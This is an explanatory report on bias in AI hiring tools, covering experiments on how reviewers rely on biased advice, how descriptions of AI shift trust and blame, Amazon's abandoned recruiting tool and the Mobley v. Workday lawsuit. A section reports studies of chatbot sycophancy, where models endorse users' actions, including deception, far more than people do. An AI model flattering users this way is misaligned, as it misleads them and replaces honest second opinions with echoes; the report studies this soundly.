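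But if a company overcorrects its hiring tool so that it reverses a stereotype, the tool is still biased. The company can't count on its reviewers to bring the results back to neutral, because they may follow the tool's recommendations.

### Why the results differ

The participants in these experiments probably relied most on advice when they had little other information. Half a second isn't long enough to study 12 faces, and nothing in the résumés that Wilson and colleagues used separated the four good candidates. The applicants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, differed visibly in age, education, income and interview score. The professionals had also just said which of these characteristics mattered to them and seen a table of their answers, so they had their own standard and reasons to disagree with the model.

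Existing opinions may also explain why advice sometimes influences people more in one direction than the other. Wilson and colleagues' participants showed no clear racial preference when they chose alone, and they followed severely biased advice about equally whether it favored or disfavored White candidates. Allan and colleagues' participants already held a stereotype, and advice that contradicted it influenced them less than advice that matched it.

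Both explanations are guesses, since the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the participants' experience, how the advice looked and what people earned for a good choice. To test the first explanation, researchers could give the same recruiters the same biased tool and vary only the gap in quality between candidates. If the explanation is right, recruiters would override the tool when it recommended a clearly weaker candidate but follow it when the candidates were close. Human review would then prevent the worst decisions but do little for the many applicants near the cut-off, where a small bias changes the most decisions.

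### When a chatbot agrees with the reviewer

A chatbot can also repeat a reviewer's own bias back to her. People like others to agree with them, and if the raters in fine-tuning prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. This may partly explain why most of the chatbots Gupta and colleagues tested gave way to misleading hints more often than their pretrained versions did.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study of AI flattery that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Across 11 leading models, AI approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when the user had deceived someone or broken the law. For example, if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. The flattering replies made users less willing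 to take responsibility or resolve a quarrel, yet users preferred these replies and trusted them more.

Users trusted the chatbot more when its approval was less informative, which is the opposite of calibrated trust. The companies have little commercial reason to change this. Hopkins and colleagues report that Cheng's team thinks current incentives favour agreeable systems because people like them and keep using them.

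The study was about personal conduct, but the same tendency could undermine a hiring decision. Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that she ranks Daniel above Aisha and asks whether it agrees. If it does, she may think she has a second opinion when the chatbot has mostly repeated hers. She would do better to ask it to compare the two applications without revealing her view. She could also start a new conversation, claim to prefer Aisha and see whether the chatbot agrees with that too.

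### When reviewers catch a bias

People can miss a large, consistent bias even when they see its results. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) asked 260 German speakers to test hiring software on two jobs, each with eight applicants. For half of the participants, the software scored Turkish applicants about 10% lower than equally qualified German ones and never put a Turkish applicant in the final selection. When the researchers asked these 130 people directly whether the software had favoured Germans, only 54 (about 41%) said yes. Of the 130 people who had used an unbiased version, 15 also said yes, so some of the 54 may have been guessing.

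People corrected some of the bias without naming it. They could adjust each score with a slider, and on average they narrowed the gap between a Turkish applicant and the equally qualified German by about 6 points. People shown the unbiased scores moved them less than 2 points in the same direction. But those who changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias. They may have seen two similar CVs with different scores and fixed the mismatch without asking whether this kept happening to Turkish applicants. So a company can't tell whether its reviewers have recognized the AI's bias just by counting how often they override it.

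The final selection seems to have made the bias more visible. In the manager round, 43 of the 83 people who were dissatisfied with the selection reported a bias, compared with 11 of the 47 who were satisfied. A whole group missing from a list may be easier to notice than slightly low scores for each of its members. People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were also somewhat less likely to notice the bias, so the reviewers whose attention matters most to an applicant may be the least likely to notice it.

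A common precaution is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everyone in the experiment with faces did this, and they kept their own answer in about two-thirds of disagreements, so the precaution probably offers some protection in the case being judged. But their initial answers in later cases still drifted towards the network's. A company that uses this method could have a few reviewers work without ever seeing the AI's scores, and check from time to time whether the other reviewers' judgements have drifted away from theirs.

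Reviewers also need feedback on how their decisions turn out. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they got too little feedback to judge either their own performance or the AI's. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend providing both feedback and guidance, but did not test whether this would help. The feedback would have to come from a source other than the AI. In the experiment with dots, people saw only the program's answers, and they learned from the biased program as well as the accurate one.

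Some of the most useful feedback would be a count of how often each group is favoured. Suppose the candidates are equally good, but a tool favours White candidates on 74% of its shortlists, the moderate level of bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. A reviewer who sees ten shortlists will typically see about seven that favour White candidates. An unbiased tool would produce seven or more about 17% of the time, so she has little reason to suspect bias. A colleague who pools 100 shortlists from ten reviewers will find about 74 that favour White candidates, and an unbiased tool would produce 74 or more less than once in 100,000 tries. The colleague could also count the reviewers' final choices, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend, because the professionals in their study still favoured some nationalities after using a model that ignored nationality.

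## How descriptions of AI change trust and reliance

People usually hear an AI tool described before they have any record of how well it works. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people deferred to the same neural network about twice as often when they believed it was an AI as when they believed it was a person. A description can therefore change how much people rely on a system. Most experiments record only whether trust or reliance goes up or down, so it is harder to tell whether a description helps people rely on the system more sensibly.

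### Less reliance and better reliance

Suppose a hiring tool recommends whether to invite each of 100 applicants, and 80 of its recommendations are right. A recruiter who has been given no description of the tool follows 90% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. She therefore decides correctly on 72 of the 80 applicants the tool is right about, and on 2 of the 20 it is wrong about.

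The company could warn her that AI has learned people's prejudices. If this makes her wary of everything the tool recommends, she might follow only 60% of its good advice and 60% of its bad advice. Or the company could tell her that the tool often undervalues applicants who have taken a career break. If that helps her recognise its mistakes, she might still follow 90% of the good advice but only 30% of the bad.

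| What she hears | Good advice followed (of 80) | Bad advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| A general warning | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| A specific weakness | 72 | 14 | 86 |

Both descriptions lower her reliance. She follows 90 recommendations with no description, 60 after the general warning and 78 after the specific one. Counting only how many recommendations she followed would make the general warning look more effective, even though it leads her to make 18 fewer correct decisions.

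If a tool is right with probability *p*, and a person follows a share *f* of its advice regardless of quality, the share of correct decisions is

*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

Following less of the advice increases the recruiter's correct decisions only when the tool is right less than half the time (*p* < 0.5). If the tool were right about only 30 applicants in 100, the general warning would raise the recruiter's correct decisions from 34 to 46. So lowering trust can make it better or worse calibrated, depending on how good the system is. To show that a description calibrates trust, researchers need to know the quality of the advice and record separately how people respond to good and bad advice.

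### Seeing one's own decisions in an algorithm

Vallor wants people to see AI as a reflection of humanity. Psychologists have tested a more personal version of this idea, in which people examine the decisions of an algorithm trained on their own decisions. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, found that people saw more bias in such an algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were the same.

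In the nine experiments described in *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* (Morewedge, 2024), participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, for example on how skilful a driver seemed or how likely they would be to rent a property. They saw relevant information, such as a star rating or the number of trips a driver had made. They also saw an irrelevant detail that could bias them, either a photograph showing the driver's age, gender and attractiveness or a name suggesting that a host was white or Black.

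The researchers then showed each participant a summary of either their own ratings or the ratings of an algorithm trained on their ratings. They explained which irrelevant detail might have influenced the ratings in the summary and asked how much it had.

People saw more bias when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm. This held for real algorithms, and also when people saw their own ratings falsely labelled as an algorithm's. It held when people could earn a cash bonus by matching the judgement of someone else who had seen the same ratings, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Women and Black participants showed the same pattern. In a final experiment, people were more likely to correct ratings they thought an algorithm had produced, and the corrected ratings were less biased as a result.

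Morewedge's explanation is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. A manager who wonders whether she is biased tries to remember whether she thought about race when hiring. If she can't recall doing so, she concludes that she chose on merit. She can't see a colleague's thoughts, so she judges him by whom he hired. The participants most prone to this blind spot about their own bias were also the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

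People also saw as much bias in algorithms trained on their own decisions as in the decisions of other participants, which supports this explanation. It seems that people noticed the bias in these algorithms because they did not quite recognise the decisions as their own. This is quite different from what Vallor hopes for, and Morewedge notes that people tend to blame the algorithm.

The extra suspicion of the algorithm was at least selective. Participants were more likely to think that race had influenced the algorithm than that it had influenced them, but they saw no such difference for user reviews, which are a fair reason to prefer a listing. A general loss of confidence in the algorithm would have affected both judgments.

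But Celiktutan and colleagues told participants which bias to look for, and managers seldom get that help at work. Most users of the hiring software that marked down Turkish applicants did not report its bias. The Celiktutan experiments also measured how people judged and corrected a set of ratings, but did not measure whether they would rely on the algorithm afterwards.

The hiring company could still try this with its managers by training a small model on each manager's past decisions and showing her how often the model would invite men and women with similar CVs. She might examine those figures more critically than she would a summary of her own decisions. The company wouldn't need to deceive her, because the effect also appeared with real algorithms.

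### Telling people that an AI has values

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested whether describing an AI system's values changes how much people rely on it. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts each, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. As people typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten more words, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

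To obtain a set of values for the AI, the researchers put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, to GPT-4o at least ten times each. They presented its answers as bar charts, which showed, for example, how important it rated family, work and religion. The participants were in four groups:

- One group saw no charts before writing.
- One saw the AI's values before writing.
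- One answered the same questions themselves, then saw the AI's values.
- One answered the questions, then saw the AI's values next to their own.

The AI supplied 36.4% of the characters in the finished texts in the group that saw no charts, compared with 23.8%, about a third less, in the group that simply saw the AI's values. The other two groups also relied on it less on average, but by amounts that chance could explain. The paper's headline figure of a 20% reduction averages all three groups that saw the AI's values.

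The researchers had expected the direct comparison to have the strongest effect. They suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person, and so more trustworthy, or that the charts may have made people's values look too simple. They did not test either explanation.

People who saw only the AI's values also wrote more personal texts. About 60% of their texts, compared with 39% in the group without charts, included details of their own, such as a cornbread recipe that other women in a small town badly wanted. Requests for leave stayed vague in every group, and most people cited a family emergency or personal matters.

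People seem to have become warier of the suggestions in general, like the recruiter after the general warning, rather than rejecting only those that conflicted with their values. When the researchers compared the suggestions with the values in the charts, they found that most were neutral. For example, a few words to finish a sentence about a meal seldom imply a view on religion or on whether to trust strangers.

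Among people who saw the AI's values, those whose own social values differed more from the AI's relied on it less. This was the one sign of a more selective response, but the analysis was exploratory, and these people might have relied on the AI less even without seeing its values.

The experiment can't show whether people were right to rely on the AI less, because a text about a favourite food has no correct version against which to judge the AI's suggestions. Less reliance may still be good if the aim is writing that sounds like the person who wrote it. This may matter more in India, where the AI supplied 44% of participants' text, compared with 18% in the United States, and where earlier research found that such suggestions make writing more Western. Gao and colleagues say that people should still be able to rely on suggestions that help them.

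### Thinking about AI next to human recruiters

People who call AI a reflection of humanity usually also mention human bias. The order in which people think about AI and human bias can affect what they believe about each.

Florian Stoeckel and colleagues surveyed more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. They asked people how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI made the selection, and how likely if human recruiters did (University of Exeter, *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*). Half answered about AI first and half about humans first (University of Exeter, *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*).

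The order of the questions shifted answers in AI's favour. People were more worried about human recruiters if they answered about AI first, and less worried about AI if they answered about recruiters first. In a survey this large, researchers can detect quite small shifts, so the result doesn't mean a large number of people changed their minds.

The survey gave respondents no information about how often AI or human recruiters discriminate. Yet their average estimate of the same risk depended on the order of the questions, so at least one of the two averages was wrong. Comparing AI with people can therefore raise trust in AI without giving anyone a good reason to trust it more.

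This could make the mirror description less effective as a warning. Someone who says that AI is biased because people are biased may want listeners to be careful with AI. But the sentence also reminds them of human bias, and in this survey that reminder made AI seem less worrying. Stoeckel and colleagues did not test that sentence, so its effect might differ, especially if the speaker also explains how a system can amplify the biases it learns.

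Weak evidence suggests that distrust of other people also affects where someone turns for advice. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, from wanting revenge on someone to looking up when the light bulb was invented. For each one, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28% of the time. Those who trusted people less were more likely to choose AI. The study is small and can't show whether distrust led students to choose AI, since a student who gets good answers from a chatbot may start to think less of other people's advice.

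### Saying whose data a system learned from

Some critics of the mirror metaphor object that AI reflects some people much more than others. A more exact description would include whose data a system learned from, but people may respond to that information with their own prejudices.

*The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026) examines whether people think of AI as having a race. *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 459 American adults, with equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Latino participants, chose a racial group for six technologies, including a chatbot and a self-driving car. On average, they chose White for 72% of the technologies.

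Because showing people a list of races can prompt them to pick one, the researchers let another 465 people answer in their own words. This group still named a race for 75% of the technologies, and in 71% of those cases the race was White. The researchers also found that associating AI with Whiteness was correlated with greater trust in its recommendations.

The researchers then varied the description of the training data. People gave less intellectually demanding work to a system described as trained on Black and Latino adults' data than to one described as trained on White adults' data or one whose training data wasn't specified. The systems were otherwise identical. Mentioning Black and Latino adults' data lowered reliance and made it less calibrated, because people had no evidence that the system was less capable.

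If a company collects data from people whom earlier systems served badly and discloses this, some customers may therefore think less of its product. But describing a mixed dataset might not have this effect, and the company could include results for each group with the description.

Information about training data can also fail to cause concern when it should. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) reports three experiments in which 769 people used a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. How well the training photographs represented different races mostly didn't alert people to bias. They judged the system by its performance instead, and thought it biased if it worked worse for one race. Black participants, however, saw more bias when all the unhappy faces in the training data were Black.

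It is sensible to judge an AI tool by its performance, but most users, like the recruiter who sees only ten shortlists, see too few results to judge it well. A company that publishes only the make-up of its training data can't expect users to work out which applicants the tool will misjudge.

### Making AI sound like a person

Critics have long worried that people will trust AI too much if others describe it as thinking, understanding or being a friend. Studies of how people already talk about AI seem to support this worry, but experiments mostly don't.

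*From tools to thieves* collected nearly 12,000 metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10% compared AI to a tool and another 10% to a brain. Only 4% compared it to a mirror or described it as imitating people. That share fell over the period, while metaphors that made AI sound human became 34% more common.

People whose metaphors suggested warmth or competence trusted AI more. Those who called it a god or a brain also tended to trust it more, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. Human-like metaphors predicted trust too, but less strongly. Demographics and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their connotations raised this to 21%. However, someone may call AI a friend because she already trusts it, so these results can't show that metaphors cause trust.

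An experiment can separate the two by assigning people different descriptions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos about language models, each under five minutes long, or no video. The first video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. The second presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions that could have intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

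Afterwards, people rated how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 among people who had watched the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. People who had watched the companion video also thought the models were more human-like, but they did not trust them more. Their average trust was 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for people who had watched the tool video, and the other two groups were in between.

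The companion video made claims about what language models are. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change, in wording alone, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most of their 815 American participants read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version stated that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them".

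Before and after reading, people answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit "some effect". Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. For both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

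A separate group became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing after reading articles about severe dangers from AI, so the method could detect a change in people's views. But Hou and colleagues did not measure whether people would rely on a particular system, and they note that human-like language might have more effect if people encounter it every day.

An Italian experiment did measure trust and also found that descriptions of AI had little effect on it. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) gave 280 people one of three texts: the story of AI's development, a description of its technical abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. The participants then imagined using six AI systems and rated how much they would trust each.

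Neither text about AI clearly changed trust compared with the recipe. The system's purpose mattered much more. People trusted AI most in insurance, less in medicine and least in personal relationships. Fewer than 100 people read each text, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that a page of general information about AI won't change trust much.

People may respond more to what a description claims than to its style, which would help reconcile these results. The companion video presented language models as potential social partners, and viewers' beliefs about the models' minds changed accordingly. Replacing "think" with a more mechanical phrase gave people little new information. If so, calling AI a "mirror" will probably make little difference unless the description also identifies specific errors the system makes.

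### Comparing reliance with the quality of advice

The companion video changed people's beliefs, but those beliefs might not affect what they do. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. For each of eight difficult factual questions, participants read a response from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's answers were correct. Half of its explanations contradicted themselves, equally often for correct and incorrect answers. For example, one response said people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

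People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the groups differed by only about two percentage points. The companion video again made language models seem to have more of a mind, but it didn't make people rely on Theta more. Its effect on beliefs may wear off with use. People who watched the video and then worked with Theta's answers rated language models' thinking abilities lower than those who only watched it.

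The machine video changed when people relied on Theta. In the whole sample, people agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its self-contradictory ones. Among people who watched the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. They were more careful with self-contradictory answers but still accepted most consistent ones, as they should if a description calibrates trust.

In this experiment, though, Theta was right just as often when it contradicted itself, so anyone who rejected more of those answers would on average reject as many right ones as wrong ones. Outside the laboratory, contradictory answers are probably wrong more often, so the machine description might improve people's decisions. It would help less against social bias, because a tool can rate women lower every time without contradicting itself.

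Job applicants also have to decide how far to trust an evaluator, and researchers can compare that trust with how well the applicants would have done. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, asked 1,191 people in the United Kingdom to write a short job application. They then decided whether to apply if the evaluator was a person, GPT-4o, a person who had seen GPT-4o's scores, or GPT-4o with a person's scores. Those who applied would earn £16 if they ranked first out of four and nothing otherwise, while those who didn't would get £4. Anyone with more than a one in four chance of ranking first would therefore earn more, on average, by applying.

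| Who evaluates | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A person, advised by GPT-4o | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, advised by a person | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Fewer people applied when GPT-4o decided alone. When a person decided with its advice, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Participants had been told nothing about GPT-4o except its role in the decision. Whether the evaluator would know the applicant's gender made no clear difference.

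The researchers obtained scores for everyone, including people who chose not to apply, to check whether people's caution made sense. Women who had avoided a competitive payment scheme in an earlier task underestimated their chances with GPT-4o. They received its best scores of any group, but only 19% of them applied when it was the sole evaluator. Some men made the opposite mistake with human evaluators. Among men who liked competition, those who applied had a lower chance of being hired than those who didn't, and this pattern disappeared when AI made the decision.

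So the women's lower trust in AI was also worse calibrated. Other information about an AI evaluator can have the opposite effect. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a field study of technology jobs in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled women's share of the top applicants, largely because women expected it to be more objective. In experiments they also cite, workers accepted an algorithm more readily if they knew it ignored gender, and the possibility of a biased algorithm deterred qualified women from applying. A company that tells applicants only that its AI reflects human prejudice may therefore lose some good candidates, even if it has already fixed the problem.

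Telling people how often a system is right is a more direct way to calibrate their trust. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with the help of an algorithm's answer. The researchers told some people that the algorithm was 65% accurate and others that it was 95%. The algorithm's answer clearly changed people's judgements on 5 of the 12 pairs in the 95% group and on none in the 65% group.

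As expected, people gave more weight to the system they believed was better, but the average difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is only modest evidence. The algorithm had influenced people more in an earlier experiment that gave no accuracy figure, perhaps because even a figure of 95% reminds people that a system makes mistakes.

A recruiter can't tell from an AI system's overall accuracy which of its recommendations to doubt. With separate accuracy figures for men and women, she could see whether to check its advice about one group more carefully.

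None of these experiments told people that AI reflects human prejudice and then measured how they treated a system's good and bad advice. Researchers could test this by giving three groups of recruiters the same hiring tool, with known errors that mostly affect women. They would tell one group that AI reflects the people it learned from, give another the tool's error rates for men and women, and tell the third nothing. If the first group rejected good and bad advice equally often because of what they were told, the description would have worked only as a general warning. If they rejected more of the bad advice about women and still followed the rest, it would have calibrated their trust.

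## Who is blamed, and how organisations and lawmakers decide on use

How people describe AI can also affect what happens after a system treats people unfairly. A company whose hiring tool scores women lower might explain that the tool learned this from human decisions. Critics of the mirror metaphor think this explanation excuses the company. Psychologists have tested part of this criticism by asking people whom they blame. Companies, courts and governments have had to decide how much weight to give the explanation.

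### Outrage at an algorithm and at a person

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight experiments with over 3,900 people. Most of the experiments used a story about an invented technology company that hired almost no women. In the basic version, an audit traced the problem to the first stage of screening, where women systematically received lower star ratings than men. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had rated the applicants, and others that a self-learning algorithm had.

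People thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the specialist, and were less outraged by what it had done. Once the researchers accounted for perceived prejudice, whether a person or an algorithm had done the screening made no further difference to outrage. People also rated the algorithm as more objective (51 out of 100, against 25 for the specialist), although both had treated women the same way.

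The first 240 people in the main test of outrage showed no clear difference, so the researchers recruited more, which makes a false positive more likely. But the difference held up after a statistical correction, and five further experiments also found it, for discrimination by race and age as well as gender.

Outrage at an act of discrimination is not the same as blame for the company behind it, and here the results are more mixed.

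| What people rated (0 to 100) | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 (no clear difference) |
| Negative opinion of the company | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

In the experiment behind the second row, people were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person (23.6 against 11.4), even before they learned of any discrimination. News of the discrimination then raised outrage less at the company using the algorithm (by 41 points, against 49), so outrage at the two companies ended up about level.

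The last row comes from an experiment with only men, who read that rejected women were suing the company. It shows the largest gap, but participants were asked about intentional discrimination, which requires a prejudiced motive. Someone who gives the company a lower score when an algorithm did the screening may be applying that requirement correctly. The experiment did not ask whether people would also excuse the company from claims that don't depend on motive, which would be more worrying.

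Participants in the eight experiments were never told that an algorithm had picked up society's prejudices, so the experiments don't directly test the mirror description. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that varied what participants knew about the algorithm's builders. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.85 when a person discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm did. Outrage rose to 5.83 when the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 when the firm was run by women and paid everyone equally.

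Learning that the builders were sexist therefore brought outrage back to the level for a human recruiter. A description that focuses on society rather than the builders could plausibly keep outrage lower. Outrage was also a poor measure of harm, since the algorithm discriminated in the same way whoever had built it. People would judge a firm with a good reputation more leniently for an equally biased product.

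Teaching people how AI works may not make them less forgiving of algorithms. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at a person and their outrage at an algorithm. They may have understood that an algorithm does not dislike women, but not asked who had chosen its data.

### Whether the organisation escapes blame

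In a Dutch experiment, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) asked 2,483 people directly about public bodies' responsibility for discrimination. People held these bodies just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when a person had. The American results differ less from this than they seem to, because outrage at the company was also about equal there once people knew of the discrimination. People may also expect more of a government office, which they can't avoid, than of a technology firm.

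The Dutch participants did assign less responsibility to a public body that had used an outside developer than to one that had developed its algorithm in-house. A public body that wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to buy its software, even though it would have more control over the data and the target if it built the software itself. If the supplier then says that its customers make the decisions, an injured citizen may find the supplier and the public body blaming each other.

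People can also blame several parties at once. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people and found that people placed a lot of blame on both developers and users when AI caused harm. Blame did not change when the system gave a simple explanation of its decision. But when the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example because it referred to someone's race or gender, people placed more blame on the developers and users, but no more on the AI.

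Such explanations are rare in practice, because a biased tool may cite only a proxy such as netball, or leave race and gender out of its reasoning. People therefore usually lack the evidence that would make them blame the developers, unless someone compares the results for different groups.

Descriptions that make AI sound human may shift blame in another way. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Participants divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

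Dividing a fixed total of blame forces this kind of trade-off. Someone who would give the company 60%, the programmer 30% and the government 10% can't give the AI 20% without lowering at least one of those shares, even if she thinks the company acted just as badly as before. Across Joo's three studies, people blamed an AI more if they saw it as having a mind. In her second experiment, they rated each party's fault separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less.

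These studies give limited support to the charge. People react less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm, but they usually still hold the organisation responsible, especially if it built the system itself. But public opinion is only one influence on what organisations do, and two well-known cases show how the explanation has worked in practice.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Bigman and colleagues based their story on a tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 and Reuters revealed in October 2018. It rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon's engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men.

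The tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Its developers edited the program to ignore the specific terms they had found, but could not be sure that it wouldn't favour men in other ways.

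A list of forbidden words can only include proxies that somebody has already noticed, and a preference for "executed" is harder to notice than a penalty for "women's". According to Reuters, the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so removing the bias would not have made it useful. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, after executives lost hope for the project. Bigman and colleagues note that the company maintains it never used the tool.

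Amazon's engineers could truthfully have said that the tool reflected the company's past applicants, but that was a reason to abandon it. If a prejudice is spread through thousands of small features of the data, engineers can't remove it by fixing a single fault. A team today would have better methods, such as comparing results for paired résumés or changing a model's internal signals for gender. It would still need a good measure of who does the job well, and it's unclear whether Amazon had one.

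The case became public only because people who had worked on the tool talked to a reporter. Applicants who suspect that a tool still in use is biased have to go to court to find out how it works.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through employers' websites running on software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools reflect employers' biases and rely on biased training data.

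Workday replied that it only supplies software, while the laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin considered this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a case. She decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers. But the laws also cover an employer's agents, and employers had allegedly given Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which employers traditionally do themselves.

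Lin illustrated the danger of Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew. If the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable. Lin thought that treating software differently from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

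Her ruling does not make every software company responsible for what its customers do. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker took no part in the choice. According to Mobley, Workday's tools are different because they recommend some candidates and reject others.

Lin then dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not given facts to show that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Even if Workday had known about unequal effects, that would not have been enough. She allowed the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that significantly disadvantage a protected group, regardless of intent.

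Arguing that an AI system learned from human data may therefore help a company answer the first kind of claim, but not the second, and it can even help the plaintiff. Lin listed the alleged bias in Workday's training data among her reasons for thinking that the tools could plausibly have caused Mobley's rejections.

### What a hundred rejections can prove

Lin also gave weight to the number of rejections, which is suggestive but depends on how hard the jobs were to get. If Mobley had a 5% chance of passing the first stage each time, and the decisions were independent, he would fail all 100 times with a probability of

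0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%.

If his chance of success was only 1% per application, the probability of a hundred rejections in a row would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, which is not unusual. Even in the first case, the rejections would point to a common cause but would not show that it was race, age or disability. A shared tool might have given him a low score each time because of something else in his résumé.

Evidence about many applicants would help, and the case could now cover more of them. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim. It held that he had substantially alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday had argued that the effects would vary because a tool may train on each employer's own workforce. The court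 rejected this as a reason to keep the claims separate, according to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

That argument depends on where the bias comes from. If it comes from each employer's records, it may differ between employers, and each applicant needs a separate case. If Workday's design adds a bias common to all of them, applicants can sue together. Nobody outside Workday can identify the source without seeing how the tools behave.

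Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country agree. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still decide it later.

In June 2026 she let the plaintiffs continue with claims under California law, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also accepted new allegations about proxies for illness, such as medical leave. Medical leave, like the employment gap in the hiring example, may reveal a disability.

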